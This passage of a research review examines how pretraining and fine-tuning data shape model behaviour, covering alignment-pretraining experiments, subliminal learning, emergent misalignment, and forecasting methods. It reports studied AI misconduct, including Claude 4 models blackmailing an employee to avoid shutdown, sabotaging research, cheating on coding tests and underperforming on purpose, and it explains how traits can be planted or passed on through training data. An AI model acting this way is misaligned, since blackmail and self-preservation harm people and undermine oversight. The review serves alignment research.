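Bladon and Bent argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from developers in the United States, France and China. They gave the models short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked them to choose which country had acted more justifiably. To separate a preference for a country from a preference for a word or position, they also switched the order of the countries, switched their roles, and asked which had acted less justifiably.

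The strongest case is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The base model's log-odds of favoring China were −0.15, which is not significantly different from neutral, while the chat model's were +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. The preference extended to invented countries, with the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" rated highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Telling the chat model to be neutral reduced the bias by about half on one version of the question.

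The evidence for a general rule is weaker. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but a sign test gives p = 0.125, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favored China afterward. Even Qwen chose China barely more often than China's opponents when it had to explain its reasoning first, although its probabilities still leaned toward China.

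The base models may also have preferences that the test did not detect. A model that always answers "A" scores exactly zero after the order of the countries is switched. Bladon and Bent checked that most models put nearly all their probability on "A" or "B", but such a model would pass that check. Yahia and colleagues found this problem on another multiple-choice test, where OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights strongly preferred certain letters and had bias scores near zero, although they showed clear bias on the sentence pairs. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes reveal an existing bias instead of creating one. Their other base models did lean slightly against China, so the test could detect some preferences before post-training.

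They also didn't measure any corpus. They describe Qwen's pretraining data as mostly Chinese and take the base model's neutrality as evidence against inherited bias. But Alibaba has disclosed little about that data, and the language of a text doesn't determine how it portrays China.

### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The two studies appear to disagree because they measure different things. Ceron and colleagues measured whether a model's pattern of opinions resembles its data, while Bladon and Bent measured how far post-training changes the strength of one preference. A correlation doesn't change when every opinion strengthens by the same factor. If post-training changes a base model's stances on three issues from 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 to 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, their correlation with the corpus stays the same. Pretraining could therefore determine which side a model takes, while post-training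 determines how strongly. In Qwen's case, though, post-training may have determined the side as well.

The evidence that pretraining matters most is better for stereotypes than for opinions about countries. OLMo 2's overall CrowS-Pairs score was 59.7% both at the end of pretraining and for the finished assistant. Some category scores changed in ways that cancelled out, with nationality rising from 53% to 58% and race falling from 59% to 56%.

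Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the part of each model's input that names the person or group, then restored the model's internal activity at one position at a time to see how much of the stereotype returned. Activity copied from the base model restored the assistant's stereotypes about as well as the assistant's own activity did, and activity copied from the assistant restored the base model's stereotypes about as well as the base model's own. This suggests that post-training mostly keeps the representations learned in pretraining, at least in the small models they tested.

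*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. It scores each model on different biases and examines which models have similar scores. Pretraining was the main cause of the biases, and random variation in training had only a small effect. This is a good reason to start a forecast with the base model, but it does not identify which corpus statistic to measure.

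To settle the dispute about countries, researchers could measure how favorably an open corpus describes each country, then give the same test to checkpoints from every stage of training. As the next step, Bladon and Bent suggest testing staged checkpoints like those of the OLMo models. The test would need to work equally well on base models and assistants. It could perhaps compare the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences, as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotypes.

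## Forecasting an assistant's conduct from what the corpus says about AI

Pretraining corpora describe AI systems as well as countries and occupations. In many novels and films, an AI deceives people or resists shutdown, and safety researchers write about how real systems might do the same. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If the model then acts the way its corpus portrays AI, measuring that portrayal could help forecast misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

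### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training on text about misaligned AIs makes a model more misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to an essay Alex Turner published in March 2025.

The hypothesis holds only if a model learns expectations from descriptions, so that training on many accounts of lying AIs raises the probability the model gives to a lie whenever a text concerns an AI. The model must also apply those expectations to the character it is playing. A base model can continue text in the voice of many characters, or personas, and the words "You are an AI assistant" indicate which one to use. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona.

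### Four versions of one corpus

To test the hypothesis, Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of the web corpus DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They varied only the text about AI. They trained the unfiltered model on the ordinary corpus. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove most documents about AI and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For the misalignment and alignment models, they added machine-written documents to the ordinary corpus, amounting to about 1% of all tokens. These included mock news articles, research papers and science fiction in which AIs take the misaligned action, for the misalignment model, or the aligned action, for the alignment model.

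The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The added documents describe the scenarios in the first group, with about 2,800 documents of each type per question, but none match the textbook questions. The researchers asked each question in four formats and with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50%.

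Other models received the added documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that went through post-training without its reinforcement learning stage and were given no instruction about how to behave.

| Added documents | Added tokens | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
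|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 0 | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| None (filtered) | 0 | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misalignment, extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Alignment, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 24% |
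| Alignment, extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 15% |

In the base models, alignment documents had a very large effect, including on the textbook questions. Filtering also lowered the rates on both the article and textbook questions. Misalignment documents spread throughout training raised the rate on the article questions by only 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions. Adding them only late in training raised both rates by at least 20 points.

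Each row reports a single training run, and the published margins of error cover only variation across question formats. Among the small Pythia models in the previous section, changing the random seed moved stereotype scores by up to 3.9 points. If seeds matter about as much here, a 36-point difference is convincing but a 6-point one is not.

### Why the rates don't follow the amount of text

A simple forecast would be that a model imitates the share of relevant text in which AIs behave badly. Take the relevant natural text as one unit, of which 0.447 shows misaligned AIs (to match the unfiltered model's score), and let s be the amount of added text. Then

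rate with alignment documents = 0.447/(1 + s)

rate with misalignment documents = (0.447 + s)/(1 + s).

No single value of s fits both models' results. The alignment model's rate of 9.2% implies that s is about 3.9, which predicts that the misalignment model would make the misaligned choice 89% of the time. Its actual rate of 51% implies an s of 0.12, which predicts a rate of 40% for the alignment model instead of 9.2%.

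One reason may be that models also learn how an AI should act from text that isn't about AI. The filtered model was trained on little text about AI, yet it chose the aligned option 69% of the time on the article questions. It may have drawn on text about how people ought to behave, or on clues in the wording of the options. Alignment documents would reinforce that influence, while misalignment documents would have to overcome it.

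Timing is a bigger problem for counting documents. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout got the same added documents in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion tokens of them earlier. It was trained on eleven times as much text about misaligned AIs but was less misaligned, at 51% against 67%. Its misalignment rate also fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. Forgetting may explain why late text has more influence, but it can't explain why extra early text would reduce the effect. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation.

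The filtering result is also hard to use for forecasting. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, because the researchers wanted to miss as little as possible. It removed any document that contained a general AI term such as "RLHF" or combined a word like "robot" with a negative one, including a news report about a public discussion of military ethics. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, even neutral and favorable discussion, and is weak evidence about the effect of negative portrayals in particular. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favor one answer position, which pulls a score toward 50% and may account for part of the gap between 45% and 31%.

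### After post-training

Post-training reduced the differences between the models and changed their order. The model with misalignment documents throughout ended at 27%, below the filtered model at 31% and the unfiltered model at 35%. When the prompt described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless", its rate was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Ranking the four main models by their base scores would have put this model last, but it came second.

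Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may help a model represent that behavior clearly, which would make it easier to suppress in post-training. Earlier research on toxic text is consistent with this. But the models that trained on misalignment documents only late in training ended at 45% and 46%, well above the unfiltered model. If the explanation is right, it applies only to early exposure, and one run per condition is weak evidence for such a specific claim.

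The model with alignment documents throughout became slightly more misaligned in post-training, with its rate rising from 9% to 13%, but it was still the least misaligned model in the table. The safety conversations in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, whereas the alignment documents were about deception and power-seeking by AIs. After further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' rates stayed roughly the same.

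Ai2's finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models reached low rates without alignment documents, scoring 17% and 15% on the article questions. They differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many other ways, including post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training produced the low rates.

### What a forced choice measures

The test measures which of two written options a model assigns a higher probability to for an AI. It doesn't let the model ask a question, refuse, or carry out a plan over many steps. Tice and colleagues chose this format because their models were too weak for realistic tasks.

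In a check of the questions, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a normal assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the options are clear, but also that a capable model can produce almost any score depending on the role it is given. A low misalignment score may therefore reflect the model's ability to identify the expected answer more than a settled disposition.

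The documents also resemble the test. The textbook questions guarded against this only partly, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping topics. In a harder test, the researchers midtrained one model on 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents written for the test scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. Scores for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, barely differed between the main models, which suggests the effect is fairly narrow.

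Nor did alignment documents protect models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples causes much broader misbehavior.

### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the most important check on scale and realism. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. It trained one on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, one on the same amount of their misalignment documents, and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. It left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

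On Tice and colleagues' questions, the alignment version did best and the misalignment version did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where the alignment and misalignment versions scored about the same on all but two of the chat evaluations. The alignment version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misalignment version on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version without added documents on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the topic more salient, whichever action the AIs in them took. This would fit the low rate of misaligned behavior in Tice and colleagues' misalignment model after post-training, although neither study tested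 the idea directly.

OpenAI also gave the models tasks to carry out as agents. Some tested whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests.

The portrayal of AI in these documents would not have helped a developer predict cheating. The experiment doesn't show why the effect faded, since the model was larger, the tests were less like the documents, and the post-training rewarded correct solutions but did nothing to reinforce the aligned persona. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents placed earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect.

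### Falling back on pretraining

Anthropic has had more success with similar methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In one scenario, the model is an agent with access to company email. It learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behavior. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to the behavior it had learned to associate with AI during pretraining.

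In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This shows that safety training had attached better conduct to the name, but not where the worse conduct came from. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source, but they did not retrain the model on a corpus without it.

They did test whether new stories could change the model's expectations. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They then trained it on ordinary conversations. Misalignment fell significantly on tests involving blackmail and other scenarios, even though the stories were not about those scenarios. A larger mix of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments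 on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmlessness.

These results seem to conflict with the weak effect of fiction in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but the content of the stories may explain the difference. In that experiment, the AI was often a minor character and much of the text went to plot and scenery, while many of Anthropic's stories narrate the AI's reasons and inner life. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the reasons matter, but they are unsure which features of the stories are necessary. Their models were also more capable, which may have helped the models apply what they learned in one setting to another.

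A model that passes the blackmail test may still behave badly elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other alignment failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Compassion for animals

Most developers train their models to be honest and harmless, so it can be hard to separate the effect of added documents from that of ordinary safety training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, avoided much of this problem by choosing a value that developers rarely train for. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal and beneficial. The model scored 77% on 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare, graded by another language model. A model trained on a similar number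 of questions with compassionate answers scored 40%, but its training data contained only 0.19 million relevant tokens, compared with 5.12 million in the documents.

In another of their experiments, one set of documents praised attention to animal welfare without mentioning AI, while a second set stated that helpful and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model trained on the second set became noticeably more compassionate. So it may matter whether a corpus connects a value to AI, as well as how often the value appears.

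The effect did not last. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, the model trained on documents scored 52.2% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 51.7%, which was not a significant difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Tice and colleagues saw more lasting effects because they added documents to a base model rather than a finished assistant. But the experiment on AI identity also began with a base model, and ordinary instruction tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of text may also matter, since Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as many tokens even in their shortest interventions.

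### Writing a persona into the corpus

If a corpus is changed only in how it portrays AIs in general, the assistant still has to be formed from many different portrayals during post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead wrote one specific character into the corpus in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half benign by token count. Each comment gives a judgment of the text based on a written constitution, and follows the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. The comments add only 0.55% to the training text.

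The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. They then tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. Adding the same comments only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas, but it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

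This is better evidence about timing than Tice and colleagues' comparison, because the early and late models learned from the same comments and documents. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and 19 points for the larger models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller experiment alone would have badly underestimated the effect in the larger models.

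The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Most of it was lost unless the example conversations were written in the style of the pretraining comments, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. A forecaster who knew everything about the pretraining corpus would still have needed to know how the developer planned to post-train the model.

The project also tested filtering harmful documents out of the training data. In its first experiments, models with 1.7 billion weights were slightly easier to jailbreak when trained on the filtered corpus than on the full one. The difference was too small to be reliable, so the safer conclusion is that filtering did not help. In a related experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and the comments but trained the model to predict only the comments. That model followed the constitution little better than one trained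 without comments. A model may need to learn what harmful text is like to learn how to judge it.

This is consistent with Tice and colleagues' study, in which misaligned choices by an AI persona fell from 45% to 31%, because the filters removed different text. Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, while the persona project filtered out toxic and harmful text of every kind and found that resistance to jailbreaks stayed about the same. Filters for dangerous technical knowledge aim instead to limit what a model can do.

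### What would reconcile the results

The findings are fairly consistent if the effect of text about AI depends on how closely the test resembles the text and on whether later training builds on the same persona. Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched their test and had a large effect. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents, and the reasoning training did nothing to preserve the persona. Anthropic's stories were also very different from the blackmail test, but they portrayed a character that the company's later training was designed to reinforce.

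OpenAI or Anthropic could test this account. If OpenAI repeated its experiment with post-training that matched the alignment documents, the three versions should differ on the agentic tests. If Anthropic put its story-trained models through reasoning training alone, much of their advantage should disappear. If OpenAI's versions still scored the same, the more likely explanation would be that the documents were too few, came too late, or taught too little about the reasons for acting well.

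Even a positive result would not provide a forecast from a natural corpus. All these studies added text or removed it in bulk. None counted how often an ordinary corpus portrays AIs as trustworthy or treacherous and then predicted a model's conduct from the count. To make such a forecast, researchers could label the documents about AI in an open corpus by how the AI behaves, whether the text gives reasons, and when in training it appears. They would then need to vary the amount of each kind, train several models at each level, and predict the results on realistic tasks before testing the models.

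The closest existing work concerns fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read and rate a fine-tuning dataset, then combined the ratings with the target model's existing tendencies and the usual frequency of each kind of failure. About 80% of the time, the system assigned a higher risk to a run that produced a failure than to one that did not. Fine-tuning datasets of about a thousand examples are far easier to read than a corpus of 500 billion tokens, and the target model already exists, so a forecaster can measure its tendencies before fine-tuning begins.

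## Forecasting behaviors that leave no visible sign in the data

A language model can rate a dataset for risk only if the risk is visible in the text. In 2025, researchers reported two effects where it may not be. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait by training on text from a model that has it, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. A keyword search would find no sign of the trait in the first case and only the narrow flaw in the second.

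### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which follows a 2025 paper by Cloud and others. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

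Reading the numbers doesn't help predict what a model will learn from them. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an ordinary model continued the list 195, 323, 338 with 355, 374, 393, while a model with a preference for pandas continued it with 343, 358, 373. Keyword searches found nothing in such data, and neither did GPT-4o, even when the researchers explained subliminal learning to it and asked it to look for hidden signals.

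The effect is fragile, though. The original experiments on open-weight models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each matrix of original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

B and A are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r sets how many numbers training can adjust. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

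Nief and colleagues varied the rank when fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion weights on the output of a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. Every training example began with an instruction identifying the model as Qwen, and when the test prompt omitted that instruction, the rank-32 student named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

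Pretraining adjusts all the weights and has no fixed opening instruction, so these results make it less likely that a stray preference would pass through a pretraining corpus in this way. The results don't explain why Cloud and others reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

Models can also learn harmful traits from harmless text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion weights on harmful medical or sports responses. On average, 83% of the resulting models' test answers were misaligned. These models then acted as teachers by answering ordinary prompts, and another model removed any misaligned answers. Student models trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original Llama.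 When the teachers answered math problems instead, the students gave misaligned answers only 26% of the time, although they trained on six times as many examples.

The amount of machine-written text is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a trait will transfer. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so full training might give lower figures. Still, developers would be sensible to record which model wrote each synthetic document, since the trait may not be visible in the text.

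### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Askin and colleagues recount the best-known example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only on insecure code came to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Later studies found similar effects from training on bad medical and financial advice. One explanation is that a model can adopt a generally misaligned persona more easily than it can learn a flaw confined to one subject.

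To study where the misbehavior spreads, Askin and colleagues combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and then tested it on all 12. Misbehavior spread more evenly across topics than across tasks. In every topic, for instance, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved as tutors much more than models trained on harmful critiques did. The main exception was that training on harmful advice often led to harmful tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks involve telling the user what to do.

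A forecaster would probably find it more useful to label harmful documents by function, such as advice or summary, than by topic.

### What may carry over to pretraining

This evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples that all have the same slant. In a pretraining corpus, such examples would be a tiny share of the text, and the model would train on a lot of other text afterwards. A new model also starts from random weights, so it doesn't share a starting point with the models that wrote part of its corpus. Most experiments on subliminal learning rely on a shared starting point, although Wang and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models. Emergent misalignment seems more likely to carry over to pretraining, because it depends on how a model generalizes from harmful text, not on a shared starting point.

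Pretraining may also affect how far misbehavior spreads later. To test this, Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence. They labeled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was harmful. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then trained every model to give the aligned answers. Finally, they fine-tuned each model to give misaligned answers on one task in one domain, and measured how often the model gave them in other domains.

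On the easiest task, the pretraining mix made little difference, and misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15 to 18 percentage points. On the hardest task, the rise roughly doubled, from about 7 points with the lowest share to 15 with the highest. More effective fine-tuning doesn't fully explain this, because the difference was proportionally much smaller in the fine-tuned domain. The published ratios imply that misaligned answers there rose by about 35 points with the lowest share and 40 with the highest.

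Two corpora could therefore produce assistants that seem equally aligned but differ in how badly they react to later fine-tuning. The experiment's numbers are a poor guide to real corpora, since even the lowest share was almost a third of the training data and the answers had no meaning. But the experiment suggests that exposure in pretraining matters most for tasks the model has not learned well, and this forecast is worth testing on natural text.

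### Simulating training without changing the weights

Wang and colleagues try to detect hidden traits with the model the developer plans to fine-tune. They call this forecasting task Data2Behavior. Their method works on hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

They first run every training example through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at each layer. They then average these states over the n examples, giving

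h = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ.

Next they ask the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, and add this average to its internal activity as it answers:

new activity = old activity + α · h.

Here α is the strength of the injection (unrelated to the α in LoRA). The method samples ten answers per question and counts how many contain the trait. The weights stay the same. If the average contains a faint trace of the trait, adding the average should push the model in roughly the direction that training would.

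The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the one for New York got the direction wrong. On average the four forecasts were off by 40.5 points, barely better than the simplest baseline, predicting no change, which was off by 46.0 points. New York may be an unfair test, since fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut its rate, to 0.8%, but a developer would want to know about that kind of side effect too.

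The choice of α also makes the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In an appendix, they describe this as the largest strength at which the model still wrote coherently, a rule that favors large predicted shifts. With 32 examples of the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 18.8% at a strength of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model's writing had begun to break down. Wang and colleagues also recorded a prediction as zero if it was too close to the original rate, using a threshold that varied between models and tasks. In a real forecast, they would have to set the threshold and the rule for choosing the strength in advance.

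A safety test raises another doubt. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions about safety topics raised its rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 41.85%. The method had predicted 47.25% by adding the average, but subtracting the average at the same strength also raised the rate, to 48%. The predicted rise therefore can't simply reflect the direction in which the data would push the model.

The method's main advantage is speed. The panda forecast took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. If the method proves reliable with a fixed strength, it could help researchers decide which datasets to examine more closely. However, the favorites experiments used LoRA, so it is also unclear whether the method can forecast full training.

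### Reading the dataset for signs of risk

Chen and colleagues instead have a language model read the dataset. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failures, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster must estimate the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. Ten of the datasets contain flaws subtle enough for a monitoring model to miss, such as business advice that praises the user's bad ideas.

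The researchers asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure as having emerged only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless questions and answers. The test set paired the five strongest models with nine datasets that the forecaster had not trained on. Failures emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%.

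Besides the failure's usual frequency and the target model's existing rate, the forecaster uses two of the language model's ratings. The specific rating measures how consistently the dataset pushes toward the failure in question, and the highest rating is the dataset's largest such score for any failure. With each of the four inputs measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

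P(failure emerges) = σ(−1.97 + 0.96 · frequency + 2.40 · highest rating − 0.50 · specific rating − 0.19 · existing rate).

A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12%. If both ratings are one standard deviation higher, the probability is 48%. The negative weight on the specific rating probably means little, because the two ratings are almost identical statistically (their correlation is 0.97) and dropping the specific one did not hurt the forecasts. The heavy weight on the highest rating is consistent with emergent misalignment, in which pushing a model strongly toward one failure tends to cause others.

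The system ranks a case with a failure above a case without one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table also gives the rates of other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model predicting its own behavior | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| The failure's usual frequency alone | 0.71 |
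| Leading language models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| All four inputs combined | 0.80 |

A good forecast needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. The Brier score measures this accuracy as the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The combined forecaster scored 0.134, while giving every case a probability of 22% would have scored 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs, ranked the cases nearly as well (0.785), but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant 22% forecast.

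Predicting a failure from its usual frequency alone works surprisingly well, but it can't help a developer choose between datasets, because that frequency is the same for all of them. When Chen and colleagues compared datasets for a single failure, frequency alone scored exactly 0.50, while the full system, which reads the data, scored 0.79.

The system is much weaker at predicting how particular models will differ. Three of its four inputs do not depend on the target model, and the fourth has little effect, so for a given dataset and failure the system gives nearly the same forecast for every model. It has also been tested only with small datasets and multiple-choice answers. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the method to pretraining by making forecasts from early checkpoints, but they have not tested this.

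### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

Preference data allows a more direct comparison because it pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the model may learn any systematic difference between them.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this idea to inspect Dolci, a preference dataset for the Olmo models, before training on it. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. They ran the dataset's answers through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to recognizable things such as refusals or religious topics. They grouped features that tend to appear together, and grouped the answer pairs by subject.

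For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The forecast compares the average score within one subject with the average across all other pairs. Suppose that among 100 pairs about dangerous requests, refusals appear only in the chosen answer 20 times and only in the rejected answer 50 times. The average is −0.30. If the average for all other pairs is +0.05, the difference is −0.35, a sign that training will weaken refusals of dangerous requests.

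These differences explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed after training (R² = 0.9). A second version, which forecasts the response to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of its groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the change with the same features, so they don't show that the forecasts would be as accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

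The method did find problems that the developers probably did not want. In Dolci, the preferred answer often complies with a dangerous request presented as fiction, and training on Dolci made the model less safe. Goodfire's June 2026 summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also describes a model that started to flatter users who proposed nonsensical theories of physics. The model's overall score for flattery had barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed this.

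The researchers also planted a known trait by rewriting 5% of the example conversations to mention goblins and altering 5% of the preference data to favor such answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Goodfire reports that its tool identified the trait and that changes to the data or training removed it. Its interventions were less effective on problems the researchers hadn't planted, only partly reducing the number of invented web links and not fully removing the flattery about physics.

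A pretraining corpus has no rejected answers, so this comparison can't be applied to it directly. A developer could perhaps compare two candidate corpora the same way, but the model would learn from everything in the chosen corpus, not only from how it differs from the other.

### Why removing the suspect examples often fails

A forecast is most useful if the developer can act on it. Chen and colleagues used theirs to filter 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, removing 244. In all four models they tested, this reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning added, as measured by multiple-choice tests. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random reduced it more. In longer, open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1 did not behave clearly better after training on the filtered data than after training on the full set.

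Google DeepMind has had similar trouble with its Gemini models. Its paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model trains on example responses. Yet filtering those responses often fails to remove an unwanted trait. In 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, also from Google DeepMind, considered seven possible reasons. For instance, the filter may miss mild examples, or subliminal learning may transmit the trait. The remaining responses may suggest a persona that would have the trait, or the prompts may leave the right behavior unclear, so that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

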